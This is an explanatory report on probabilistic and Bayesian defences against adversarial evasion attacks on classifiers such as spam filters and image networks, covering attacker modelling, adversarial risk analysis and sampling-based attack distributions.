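# Probabilistic defences against adversarial data: modelling the attacker and inferring the clean input

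## What an attacked input is and what a probabilistic defence computes

A probabilistic defence against adversarial data is a way to protect a trained model from people who alter its inputs to make it give wrong outputs. The defender assigns probabilities to the alterations an attacker might make and uses them to infer what the original input probably was. This approach applies Bayesian statistics to a problem in adversarial machine learning, a field whose early work dealt largely with spam filters and fraud detectors.

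A classifier is a model that attaches a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate", to an input described by a list of features. Its builders fit it to labelled examples and assume that later inputs will come from the same source. An opponent with something to gain breaks that assumption. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who discover that one huge transaction raises an alarm and start making several smaller ones. Throughout this report, x is the clean input, before any manipulation; x' is the observed input, which the model receives; and y is the label. If nobody interferes, x' equals x, but the defender cannot tell directly whether anyone has.

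An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time and leaves the training data alone. (Poisoning, the corruption of the training data themselves, is a separate problem.)

### Two attacked inputs

The simplest way past many spam filters is to add harmless words. A naive Bayes filter, long the standard kind, treats each word as separate evidence and combines the evidence into a spam score, so a word that is common in ordinary mail lowers the score even when the rest of the message looks like spam. Rios Insua and colleagues let a simulated spammer add one such word to each spam message in a public dataset. The filter's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%. The false alarm rate did not change because the spammer altered only spam.

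The same paper contains the standard image case. A fairly simple neural network labelled 99% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection correctly. Under a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method, accuracy dropped to 62%. The attacker calculates how the model's loss, a numerical measure of its error, responds to each pixel, and then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

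x' = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

In one of the resulting pairs a person sees a 2 both times, while the network labels the altered image a 7.

That figure dates from 2020, and one step is a weak attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times, pulling the image back after each one so that it stays within a fixed distance of the original. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, ran 50 such steps against an undefended network on the same digits, and accuracy fell from 96% to 6%. They used a different network and a different limit on the size of the change, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they still indicate that repeating the step makes the attack stronger.

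### What the attacker knows

Both gradient attacks require the model's weights, which most outsiders don't have. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, he knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, he knows little or nothing, though he may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, he has partial knowledge. He might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model but not its training data.

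Opinions differ on which level of attacker knowledge matters most. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and justifies studying white-box attacks mainly as a test against the worst case. Rios Insua and colleagues think perfect knowledge almost never occurs except among insiders, and regard grey-box attacks as the usual case in security. Defenders can rarely tell how much an attacker knows about their own system, so they are uncertain about that too.

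### The Bayesian vocabulary

A Bayesian starts from a prior, p(θ), which expresses what she believes about the model's parameters θ before seeing data. The likelihood, p(D|θ), is the probability of the training data D if the parameters were θ. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, p(θ|D), her beliefs after seeing the data. To label a new input she doesn't have to pick one value of θ. She averages over all of them, weighted by the posterior, and obtains the predictive distribution:

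p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Below, p(y|x) is short for this.

To decide what to do with a message, the defender needs probabilities and a utility, a number for how good or bad each outcome is. She then picks the action whose utility is highest on average. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave a correct decision +1, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10. With those values, she should block a message only when the probability of spam exceeds about 85%. They also tried a penalty of 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message, which raises the threshold to 99.8%.

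Most of these integrals have no exact solution. The usual approach is to estimate them by Monte Carlo, which means drawing many random values from the distribution, evaluating the quantity of interest at each, and averaging the results.

### The central rule

If the defender knew the function a that turns a clean input x into the attacked input x' = a(x), and no two clean inputs gave the same x', she could undo the change and classify the original. In practice she doesn't know a, and even if she did, several clean inputs may give the same x'. For example, if a spam message contains the word "meeting", the attacker may have added it, or it may have been there from the start.

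What remains open to her is to consider every original that could lie behind x' and to average the model's answers over them:

p(y|x') = ∫ p(y|x) p(x|x') dx

For inputs such as word lists a sum replaces the integral. The weights p(x|x') are the posterior over clean inputs, and Bayes' rule supplies them:

p(x|x') ∝ p(x'|x) p(x)

A possible clean input therefore gets a high weight if it is common in clean data and the attacker would be likely to turn it into the input the defence received.

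Suppose an undefended network confidently classifies an image as a slightly odd 7. The image may be an unaltered 7 or an altered 2. To use invented numbers, suppose clean 2s of the relevant sort are twenty times as common as 7s this odd, and that an odd 7 has a 90% chance of arriving unchanged, while such a 2 has a 10% chance of becoming this image. The weights are then 1 × 0.9 for the 7 and 20 × 0.1 for the 2, which gives the 2 a posterior probability of about 69%. If the network is nearly certain of the right label for each original, the defended prediction is "2", also with a probability of about 69%.

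The rule rests on an assumption that is easy to miss. It takes the label to depend on the clean input alone, so that once x is known, the alteration carries no further information about y. For digits this is reasonable, since a 2 with shifted pixels is still a 2. Spam is different, because only spammers tamper, and signs of tampering are themselves evidence of spam. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, handle this by keeping the label inside the attack probabilities:

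p(y|x') ∝ p(y) Σ p(x'|x, y) p(x|y), summed over the possible originals x

For legitimate mail the sum shrinks to a single term, the message as it stands.

In either form, the calculation needs a model of clean data, p(x); an attack distribution, p(x'|x), which some papers call the adversarial channel; and a way to invert that distribution to infer x from an observed x'. The defender specifies the distribution from x to x' because the attacker works in that order and she can simulate him on a computer. Inverting it is harder, partly because, as Arce and colleagues point out, many realistic attacks are iterative searches that anyone can run but for which no formula gives the probability of a particular result. Even a small digit image also has far too many possible originals to list.

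For this reason, *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* (2020) treats sampling from p(x|x') as a key requirement. Given N such samples x₁, …, x_N, the central rule becomes a Monte Carlo average, (1/N) Σ p(y|xₙ). The work appeared in a statistics journal in 2024 as *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*, by Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues.

Naveiro, in *Adversarial ML*, a set of lecture slides, reports what this did for four spam classifiers when the attacker inserted good words:

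| Classifier | Clean mail | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with the averaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.1% | 77.4% | 92.4% |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 68.1% | 91.7% |
| Neural network | 90.5% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 66.3% | 82.0% |

With the defence, logistic regression recovered nearly all the performance it had lost to the attack, and the neural network recovered about a third. The defended naive Bayes filter did better on attacked mail than the undefended one did on clean mail, which may well be because signs of tampering help show whether a message is spam. Dalvi and colleagues had noticed a similar effect, that if spammers seldom send a message unaltered, a suspicious-looking message with no sign of alteration is probably legitimate.

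### Training against the worst case

The best-known alternative, adversarial training, uses no attack probabilities at all. In the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made standard, the defender looks for the parameters that solve

minimise over θ the average, over training examples, of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the perturbation and ε the largest size allowed. For each training example she searches for the most damaging perturbation within the limit, usually with PGD, and then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed example in place of the clean one. It isn't obvious that this should work, since the worst perturbation shifts as the parameters change. The paper appeals to Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. For continuously differentiable functions, the gradient calculated at the worst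 perturbation does point towards a lower worst-case loss.

An advantage of this approach is that the defender needs no theory of what the attacker wants and no model of clean data. If she could solve the inner problem exactly, a low loss on an example would hold against any attack within the limit. But she can't do this for any but small networks, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case.

The limit "within distance ε" also describes some attacks poorly. It suits invisible changes to an image reasonably well, but a spammer cares about the effort and expense of each alteration and whether the message still sells the product. Arce and colleagues' main objection is that the method defends against one deterministic attack and doesn't account for the defender's uncertainty about which attack will come. They also derive the method as a limiting case of their own framework that assigns all the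 probability to a single attack.

### Dalvi and colleagues, and what each side knows

Dalvi and colleagues used the sum over possible originals in 2004, before adversarial training existed, in a paper that modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, with costs and rewards for both. They analysed one move by each player instead of looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The number of available strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features, and an equilibrium assumes optimal play by an opponent who may well not play optimally.

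The spammer moves first, against an ordinary naive Bayes filter. He finds the cheapest set of changes that would get his message through and makes them if they cost less than he stands to gain. In the main experiment a message that got through was worth 20 to him and each added word cost 1. The filter's operator can run the same calculation. For any message x' that arrives, she identifies every spam message the spammer would have turned into x', and adds up their probabilities:

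p(x'|spam) = Σ p(x|spam), summed over all x with A(x) = x'

Here A is the spammer's optimal plan. This is the central rule with an attack distribution that contains only zeros and ones.

On a collection with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 when nobody interfered. Once the spammer could add words, it missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware one 164. But in every case, the adversary-aware filter was built using the costs and reasoning of the same spammer who attacked it. The experiment therefore shows how much a correct model of the attacker helps, but provides little evidence about how the filter would perform with a wrong one.

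The paper assumed that each side knows all the other's parameters, acknowledged that this is unlikely in practice, and expressed the hope that rough guesses would be enough. Game theorists call the assumption common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and knows that this is known. Lowd and Meek soon objected in *Adversarial Learning* that it is unrealistic to suppose the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and they studied how an attacker might learn about it.

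The defender's difficulty is how much she must know about the attacker. Naveiro and colleagues observe that under common knowledge she could calculate his attack exactly, so every weight is 0 or 1. This makes the calculation brittle, because if a real spammer adds one word more than the optimal attack requires, the true original gets a weight of 0 and drops out of the sum, whatever else the message contains. Weights between 0 and 1 keep it in the sum.

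Common knowledge is a poor assumption in security because opponents have reason to hide what they want and what they can do. One standard remedy is to use a Bayesian game, in which each side has private information and the other holds beliefs about it. Rios Insua and colleagues think this still assumes too much, because the two sides must share a common prior over that private information, and it is hard to see how a fraudster and a bank would arrive at one. *SHERLOC* (2026), which tries to reconstruct attackers from their attacks, argues that the defender almost never knows the attacker's beliefs, objective or capabilities, and reliably knows only the input itself. Even when attacks have been observed, the paper finds limits to recovering the attacker exactly and looks instead for hypothetical attackers who would have behaved the same way.

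Naveiro, Ríos Insua and their co-authors respond with adversarial risk analysis, which advises only the defender. She treats the attacker's choice as random and derives its probabilities from a model of his decision, in which his utilities and beliefs are themselves uncertain. He doesn't have to agree with her model or know that it exists.

### When to do the work

The defender also has to decide when to use the attack distribution. In a prediction-time defence, which Arce and colleagues call reactive, she trains the model on clean data as usual and applies the central rule to each input as it arrives. If her view of the attacker changes, she can replace the attack distribution without retraining the model. However, she has to solve an inference problem for every input, which requires a model of clean data.

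In a training-time, or proactive, defence, the defender simulates attacks on the training examples and trains the model on the results, so that it can predict directly from the altered input x'. Prediction is then as fast as with an undefended model and requires no model of clean data, but the defender must retrain if she changes her assumptions about the attacker. Arce and colleagues prove that training-time and prediction-time defences lead to different predictive distributions, even with the same attack distribution. In the prediction-time defence the label depends on the clean input, whereas the training-time defence models the label as though the altered input had produced it.

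## Describing the attacker as a decision maker with unknown aims and beliefs

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) introduced the approach of that name, with auctions as the main application. Later work applied it to counterterrorism, and then to spam and malware filters.

In 1982 Kadane and Larkey, and Raiffa in a book on negotiation, proposed that a player should assign probabilities to an opponent's possible actions and choose the response that does best on average. The game theorist John Harsanyi was among the critics. According to Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (2012), the key objection was that such probabilities are very hard to assess.

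Adversarial risk analysis breaks the question of what an attacker will do into smaller ones. The operator of a spam filter may have little idea how likely a spammer is to add the word "meeting" to a message, but a better idea of what a delivered message is worth to him, what he loses by altering it and how he expects the filter to react. If he chooses sensibly given these things, her probabilities for them determine her probabilities for his choice.

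*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) divides the defender's uncertainty into three parts. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that remains in the outcome after both sides have acted. Epistemic uncertainty is about the attacker's utilities, beliefs and resources. Concept uncertainty is about how the attacker makes decisions, since he might calculate, look for an equilibrium or pick at random. Work on classifiers has concentrated on epistemic uncertainty, and usually deals with concept uncertainty by assuming that the attacker maximises expected utility.

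### From his decision to her probabilities

The defender begins by listing what the attacker can do. The spam study by Naveiro and colleagues represents each message by which of 54 words it contains, and the spammer can either leave the message unchanged or add one word it lacks. This gives the spammer at most 55 options. If the spammer could change any number of words, there would be 2⁵⁴ options, so in practice the defender has to limit the list. The limit is also an assumption about what spammers do.

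Each attack a turns the spam message x into a(x). Let p_a be the probability, in the spammer's opinion, that the filter will block a(x). His expected utility is then

EU(a) = p_a · u(blocked, a) + (1 − p_a) · u(passes, a)

where the utilities u include the cost of carrying out a. He may be unsure about p_a himself, but because the formula is linear in p_a, only his average estimate matters.

If the defender knew u and p_a, she could calculate his best attack. Since she doesn't, she replaces them with random quantities U and P_a, whose distributions express her uncertainty about him. His best attack then becomes random too:

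A*(x) = the attack a that maximises P_a · U(blocked, a) + (1 − P_a) · U(passes, a)

This is the random optimal attack, and the probability that A*(x) equals a is her probability that the spammer will choose a. When each attack on x leads to a different message, as adding different words does, these probabilities are also the values of the attack distribution p(x'|x) for spam. Any particular spammer has definite aims and beliefs and makes one choice, so the attack is random only because she doesn't know which spammer she faces.

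There is rarely a formula for the probabilities, so she estimates them by simulation:

1. Draw one value for each unknown: his gains, his costs, his attitude to risk, and his belief about how the filter will treat each altered message.
2. Calculate the expected utility of every attack on the list under those values, and record which attack comes out best.
3. Repeat this K times. The share of draws in which an attack wins is the estimate of its probability.

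Naveiro and colleagues used K = 1,000, which puts the standard error of a probability near one half at about 0.016. Rare attacks are a bigger problem, because an attack that wins once in 5,000 draws will probably not win at all in 1,000, and an estimate of zero would rule out a possible original. For small K, they suggest adding one to every count. The estimate is then (wins + 1) / (K + number of attacks), so no attack on the list gets a probability of zero.

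### A spammer with one word to add

Suppose a filter looks at only two words, one typical of spam and one harmless. A spammer has a message that contains the spam word but not the harmless one, and his only possible attack is to add the harmless word. He gains 1 if the message passes and nothing if the filter blocks it. He thinks the filter will block the message with probability 0.9 as written and 0.5 if he adds the harmless word.

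Leaving the message alone is worth 0.1 to the attacker on average, and adding the word is worth 0.5 minus its cost, so he adds it whenever the cost is below 0.4. If the operator knows only that the cost lies between 0 and 0.8, and regards every value in that range as equally likely, the probability q that the attacker adds the word is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

If she had assumed that the cost was exactly 0.3, she would have concluded that he always adds the word, so q = 1. A cost of exactly 0.5 would have given q = 0. Assuming common knowledge therefore makes her certain about what he will do, and her conclusion depends on whether the assumed cost is below or above 0.4.

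So far she has treated his beliefs as known. Suppose instead that his estimate for the altered message is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The benefit of adding the word then ranges from 0.2 to 0.6.

| Operator's view of the cost | q if his estimate is 0.5 | q if his estimate is between 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Between 0 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

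Doubt about his beliefs moves q away from 0 and 1 even when she knows his costs exactly. In the bottom row this doubt doesn't change q, because with a uniform cost q depends only on the average benefit, which is still 0.4.

Rios and Rios Insua discuss another way to get probabilities between 0 and 1, proposed by Paté-Cornell and Guikema. It uses single estimates of the attacker's utilities and probabilities, and makes each attack's probability proportional to its expected utility. With a cost of 0.3, leaving the message alone is worth 0.1 and adding the word 0.2, so the rule gives q = 2/3. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected utility would take the better option every time. In their approach, the probability measures the defender's ignorance, so it should move towards 0 or 1 as she learns more about the attacker, whereas the proportional rule would still give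 2/3 even if she knew everything about him.

### Choosing the distributions

The defender still has to specify her beliefs about each unknown. The talk slides *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) list three sources for these beliefs: records of past attacks, expert knowledge, and non-informative distributions, which are deliberately vague and suit quantities she knows almost nothing about.

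Naveiro and colleagues modelled the spammer's gains with gamma distributions, which cover only positive values and can take many shapes. A gamma distribution has just two parameters, which the operator can set from a best guess and an estimate of how far off it might be. They gave the gain from a delivered message a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.01, and used the same values for the loss from a blocked one. The spammer's cost per changed word was drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6. A variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, so the operator is confident that she knows the spammer's gain to within a few per cent.

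Attitude to risk enters through the way gains and costs become utility:

U = exp(ρ · (gain − cost)), with ρ drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6

When ρ is positive, this formula describes someone who likes gambling. With ρ = 0.5, the spammer values a coin toss between gaining 5 and losing 5 as much as a certain gain of about 3.6, whereas a risk-neutral spammer would value it at zero. Naveiro and colleagues assume the spammer is risk-prone but don't argue for it. The assumption may well fit people who send millions of messages in the hope of a few replies, but a defender who disagrees can change the formula without changing the rest of the procedure.

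His belief about the filter is the hardest input. It is a probability, so a beta distribution, which lives between 0 and 1, is the natural choice. Naveiro and colleagues centre it on r, the probability of spam that the operator would herself assign to the altered message, and give it a variance v. The two parameters of the beta distribution follow:

δ₁ = ((1 − r)/v − 1/r) · r²  and  δ₂ = δ₁ · (1/r − 1)

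The variance can't be as large as she likes. Past a certain point the distribution piles up at the ends, so that she would be expecting the spammer to be nearly sure that the filter will block the message or nearly sure that it won't, with little in between. To exclude this they require

v ≤ the smaller of r²(1 − r)/(1 + r) and r(1 − r)²/(2 − r)

They describe the condition as concavity, but the bound actually ensures that δ₁ and δ₂ are both at least 1, which is enough to prevent a second peak. For r = 0.5, the largest permitted variance is 1/12, which makes the distribution flat. For r = 0.9, the maximum is only about 0.008, a standard deviation of 0.09. In their experiments, they set the variance between 1% and 90% of the maximum, using this single parameter to represent how uncertain the operator is about the spammer's beliefs.

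Centring the spammer's belief on r makes sense if he has to guess, but is less convincing if he can send test messages through the filter, since he would then be close to certain how it treats them, whatever probability the operator assigns.

Not every application needs all these parts. In *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego (2020) treat the cost of an attack as negligible and set the attacker's utility to 1 if the message passes and 0 if it doesn't. The random optimal attack is then the message that the attacker thinks the filter is least likely to block, and his belief is the only unknown. They set its variance at 10% of the cap, which they regard as a moderate lack of knowledge. The drawback is that only the list of permitted attacks restrains the attacker. The spammer in the two-word example would always add his word, since 0.5 is less than 0.9.

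When there are more than two labels, the attacker may value some errors more than others. In the malware application of *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach*, a program can be a trojan, adware, a virus or benign, and the attacker gains when one of the harmful kinds passes as benign. The paper's general method scales his utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and gives each a beta distribution. If the defender knows only how the utilities are ordered, for example that a disguised trojan is worth more to him than disguised adware, she can draw both values at random and discard any pair in the wrong order. The paper centres the attacker's belief about an altered program on the classifier's average output over plausible originals near that program, and the defender can give closer originals more weight.

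### His beliefs about her beliefs

The choice of r ignores a regress in the spammer's beliefs. His expectations of a filter depend on how he thinks its operator has set it up, which depends partly on what he thinks she expects from spammers. To model his beliefs properly, she would have to describe his view of her word frequencies, her utilities and her probabilities for his attacks. She can make reasonable guesses about the first two. But the attack probabilities are what she set out to find, and describing his view of them requires his view of her view of his view, and so on with no logical stopping point.

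Rios and Rios Insua show how to handle uncertainty about the attacker in an example about air travel. A government department must decide whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and terrorists decide at the same time whether to try a hijacking. The department assigns probability 0.8 to facing a group able to analyse its own problem (Class I), and 0.2 to facing a group whose reasoning the department knows nothing about (Class II).

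For Class I, the analysis starts at the deepest level, with what these terrorists think the department believes about the chance of an attack. The department has no information on this, so it uses a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. It repeatedly draws a value from this distribution, along with the utilities and probabilities that the terrorists might attribute to the department, and works out whether it would choose marshals. It then centres a beta distribution on the share of draws in which it would choose them, and uses this to represent the terrorists' belief that marshals will be on board. Finally, the department draws 10,000 times from that distribution and from its beliefs about the terrorists' aims, and solves their decision problem for each draw. They attack in 84% of the draws.

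For Class II it stops one level earlier and states a distribution, centred on 75%, for their belief that marshals will be on board. They attack in 39% of the draws. Weighting the two classes gives an attack probability of 0.75. The expected utility is then 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

The defender should therefore continue the analysis for as long as there is information to add, then close it with a direct judgement or a non-informative distribution. Rios and Rios Insua add that if changing the closing distribution changes the final recommendation, the defender has stopped too early and should gather more intelligence. The marshals example passes this test comfortably. Under the department's own utilities, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 31%. The probability is higher than that for both classes, so neither the 0.8 nor the exact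 shape of the deepest distribution affects the recommendation.

A related way to limit the regress comes from experimental economics. In level-k thinking, a level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent. A level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on. An ordinary spam filter is at level 0, a spammer who finds the easiest way past it is at level 1, and an operator who anticipates that spammer is at level 2. Dalvi and colleagues stopped at level 2 in 2004, with every quantity fixed. Banks and colleagues report experimental evidence that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. That is a reason not to model many levels, though people who evade filters for a living may reason further than experimental subjects. Banks and colleagues think it more natural to stop where the information runs out than at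 a level fixed in advance.

In the spam study, Naveiro and colleagues model only a few levels of the spammer and filter reasoning about each other. Their spammer expects the filter to account for tampering crudely, by treating every spam message that could have been changed into the observed one as if it certainly had been. This assumption gives a usable r for each altered message without further levels.

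### Bayes-Nash equilibrium and the common prior

Game theory stops the regress by deriving all beliefs about beliefs from a common prior, so they never have to be listed one by one. In a Bayesian game, as Harsanyi formulated it, a player's type consists of their private utilities and beliefs, and nature draws the types from the common prior. A strategy specifies what each type of a player would do. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every type of each player does as well as it can, given the other player's strategy and the common prior.

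In some situations this makes no difference to the defender's decision. Take a spammer who can see the filter's settings before he acts, and who is equally likely to be of a type with costs of 0.3 or a type with costs of 0.5. If he faces the same blocking probabilities as before, the low-cost type adds the word and the high-cost type doesn't, so q = 0.5. The defender could have got the same number from adversarial risk analysis by assigning a probability of one half to each cost. Banks and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the defender moves first and the attacker observes her move. Her probability for an attack equals the total prior probability of the types that would choose it:

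p(a|d) = Σ π(τ), summed over the attacker types τ whose best response to her decision d is a

Adversarial risk analysis can then serve as a way of constructing the types and the prior, which game theory takes as given.

The two approaches can give different results when neither side sees the other's choice before acting. Rios Insua and colleagues treat black-box attacks this way, and white-box attacks as the case in which the attacker observes the defence. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of such a simultaneous game, the spammer correctly understands the operator's strategy. The figures of 0.9 and 0.5 would no longer be inputs, because they would have to match what the filter does in equilibrium. Adversarial risk analysis allows the spammer to be mistaken about the operator's strategy, and the operator to be uncertain about how he is mistaken.

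An example in Rios and Rios Insua shows how a defender can benefit from modelling an attacker's mistaken beliefs. A defender has split her resources evenly between two sites, and an attacked site survives with probability equal to its share of the resources. The attacker can see her move resources but doesn't know the initial split. If both sides knew it, she should leave the split alone, and whichever site he attacked would survive with probability 0.5. But she believes that he overestimates what she has at Site 1. Given that belief, her best choice is to move 15% of the total from Site 1 to Site 2, leaving 35% at Site 1 and 65% at Site 2. Under her model, he will then attack Site 2 with probability 0.94, and the attacked site will survive with probability of about 0.63. This improvement depends entirely on her being right about his mistake. If he attacks Site 1 after all, it survives with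 probability 0.35, whereas the even split would have given her 0.5 whatever he did.

Assuming a common prior is useful, however hard it is for opponents to arrive at one, because it forces the analyst to make the two sides' beliefs consistent. Adversarial risk analysis lacks this check, so a defender can attribute convenient errors to her opponent.

### Elicited distributions and fixed values

A sceptic can fairly call all these distributions guesswork. Defenders do not interview spammers about their attitude to risk, and the formulas for gamma and beta distributions may make invented numbers look well founded. The method also needs more inputs than standard game theory. Banks and colleagues count four for a standard game-theoretic analysis (the utilities of both sides and the probabilities that each assigns to the outcomes), five for a level-1 analysis and seven for a level-2 analysis. In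 the level-1 and level-2 analyses, the inputs that concern the opponent are distributions, where game theory uses single values. Banks and colleagues conclude that all of these methods take significant effort.

The usual reply is that fixing a single value is also a guess, and a stronger one. Setting the spammer's cost at 0.3 treats every other value as impossible. In the two-word example, a fixed cost of 0.39 gives q = 1 and a fixed cost of 0.41 gives q = 0, although nobody could tell those two spammers apart. With a range that starts at 0, raising the upper end from 0.8 to 1 moves q only from 0.5 to 0.4. Rios Insua and his co-authors make the same argument more generally, citing work by Ekin and colleagues in which solutions based on point estimates of the attacker's judgements were less stable than those that allowed for uncertainty about them.

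The reply succeeds against fixed values, but it justifies only distributions wide enough to include the true value. An operator who is sure that the cost lies between 0.45 and 0.8 gets q = 0, just as she would if she fixed it at 0.5. Banks and colleagues give the general rule that if the operator believes the most an attack could be worth to the attacker is always less than the least some other attack could be worth, she assigns the first attack probability zero. The limits of a distribution can therefore matter more than its shape, and the argument against fixed values gives little support to the very narrow gamma distributions in the spam study.

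Making the attacker model as vague as possible can also reduce accuracy. Naveiro and colleagues simulated a spammer whose gains, costs and risk attitude were exactly at the centre of the operator's distributions. The filter's accuracy fell as they widened the operator's distribution for the spammer's beliefs, although it stayed above 90%. Only tests against attackers who differ from the operator's assumptions can show how well the defence handles a spammer far from the centre.

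The attacker may also not maximise expected utility. Guikema, McLay and Rothschild (2012) list this assumption, along with common knowledge of rationality, among those in game-theoretic models that describe real behaviour poorly. Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption of common knowledge, but most applications still assume that the attacker maximises expected utility. Rios and Rios Insua defend this assumption for terrorists by citing research that finds they use limited resources where they expect to do significant damage. They also note that the same procedure could use other models of choice. Banks and colleagues suggest prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, or a mixture of several kinds of attacker. If the operator in the two-word example thought there was a 20% chance that the spammer always adds harmless words out of habit,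 and an 80% chance that he calculates as before, q would rise from 0.5 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

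## Building the attack distribution from known attack methods or from data

If a spammer can add one of 54 words, a computer can solve his decision problem thousands of times. An image attacker, however, can change every pixel by any amount, and the defender may have little idea what he gains from a misread digit. But she usually knows which attack methods are in use, and most of them follow the gradient of the model's loss. She can start from such a method and add randomness wherever she is unsure how the attacker would use it.

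The defender's options depend on whether she can evaluate the attack distribution or only simulate it. Simulating it means drawing an attacked input x' from a clean input x, while evaluating it means calculating p(x'|x) for a given x and x'. Applying Bayes' rule directly requires evaluation. If she can only simulate, she has to either generate many attacked inputs and look for ones that resemble the observed input, or use simulated attacks during training, which doesn't require evaluating p(x'|x).

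### Gaussian noise

The simplest choice ignores the attacker's aims:

x' = x + η, with η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Each pixel changes by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The probability density depends only on the distance between the two images and is proportional to exp(−‖x' − x‖² / 2σ²), with the same constant for every x, so it is easy to compute.

Arce and colleagues prove that this choice leads to randomised smoothing, an existing defence known for giving high-probability guarantees against small changes. If the defender regards all clean inputs as equally likely in advance and uses a single best estimate of θ, the posterior over clean inputs is N(x', σ²I), the same noise centred on the observed input. Her prediction is then the model's average output over noisy copies of x', as in randomised smoothing.

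Noise is a poor description of an attacker because it has no preferred direction. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so noise of length 2 typically moves the image by about 2/√784 ≈ 0.07 in any particular direction. An attacker who follows the gradient can move the image the full distance of 2 in a damaging direction. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) tested a network trained on one-step gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network withstood 89% of random perturbations at the smallest scale they tried, but classified only 0.01% of images correctly under PGD.

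### Gradient attacks with a random part

The fast gradient sign method with a fixed step size turns each x into exactly one x', so its attack distribution puts all the probability on a single point. Arce and colleagues spread it out by adding noise to a similar one-step attack:

x' = x + ε · g/‖g‖ + η

Here g is the gradient of the loss at x, ε is the length of the step and η is Gaussian noise as before. The PGD version takes T steps of size α before adding the noise:

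xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · gradient of the loss at xₜ), then x' = x_T + η

The symbol Π stands for pulling the image back to within the allowed distance of the original.

The Gaussian noise added at the end of the attack lets the defender evaluate p(x'|x). If the starting point, step size and number of steps are fixed, the attack leads from x to one endpoint, and p(x'|x) is a Gaussian density centred on that endpoint. The defender has to rerun the attack for every possible original, and she needs a label for each one because the loss depends on the label. If the attack starts from a random point, she also has to average the density over many runs.

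The defender may also be unsure how much effort the attacker will make. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* draws the number of steps from a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts. The step size comes from a gamma distribution or, preferably, a rescaled beta distribution, which excludes values too small or too large to be useful to the attacker. For any given number of steps, varying only the step size traces a single curve through a 784-dimensional space, and a real attack would almost never land exactly on it, so the paper's algorithm also adds noise to the pixels at every step. The density is then an average over every path the attack could have taken, and in practice simulation is the only way to work with it.

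### Langevin sampling

In the attacks above, the distribution is whatever the randomised program happens to produce. The defender can also write down the distribution first and then look for a way to sample from it. Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, use

p(x'|x) ∝ exp(γ · loss(θ, x', y)) if ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

γ controls how strongly the attacker favours high loss. The usual classification loss is −log p(y|x'). Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 1% on one altered image and 99% on another. With γ = 1, the first image is 99 times as likely as the second. The ratio falls to 1.6 with γ = 0.1 and rises to about 10²⁰ with γ = 10. The distribution becomes uniform over the allowed perturbations as γ approaches zero, and as γ grows it concentrates on the highest-loss perturbations, which adversarial training searches for.

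Langevin dynamics samples from such a distribution by combining gradient steps with noise:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + hγ · gradient of the loss at xₜ + √(2h) · wₜ), with wₜ ~ N(0, I)

The gradient pushes the image towards higher loss, and the noise stops it from settling at a peak. If the step size h is small and the run is long, the draws approximately follow the target distribution. The idea was in use by 2020, when *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* proposed a version with shrinking steps. In *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020) also used it to train networks on a distribution that favours high-loss points close to each training example.

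Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir replace the fixed limit with a penalty for distance:

p(x'|x) ∝ exp(c₂ · loss(θ, x', y) − c₁‖x' − x‖²)

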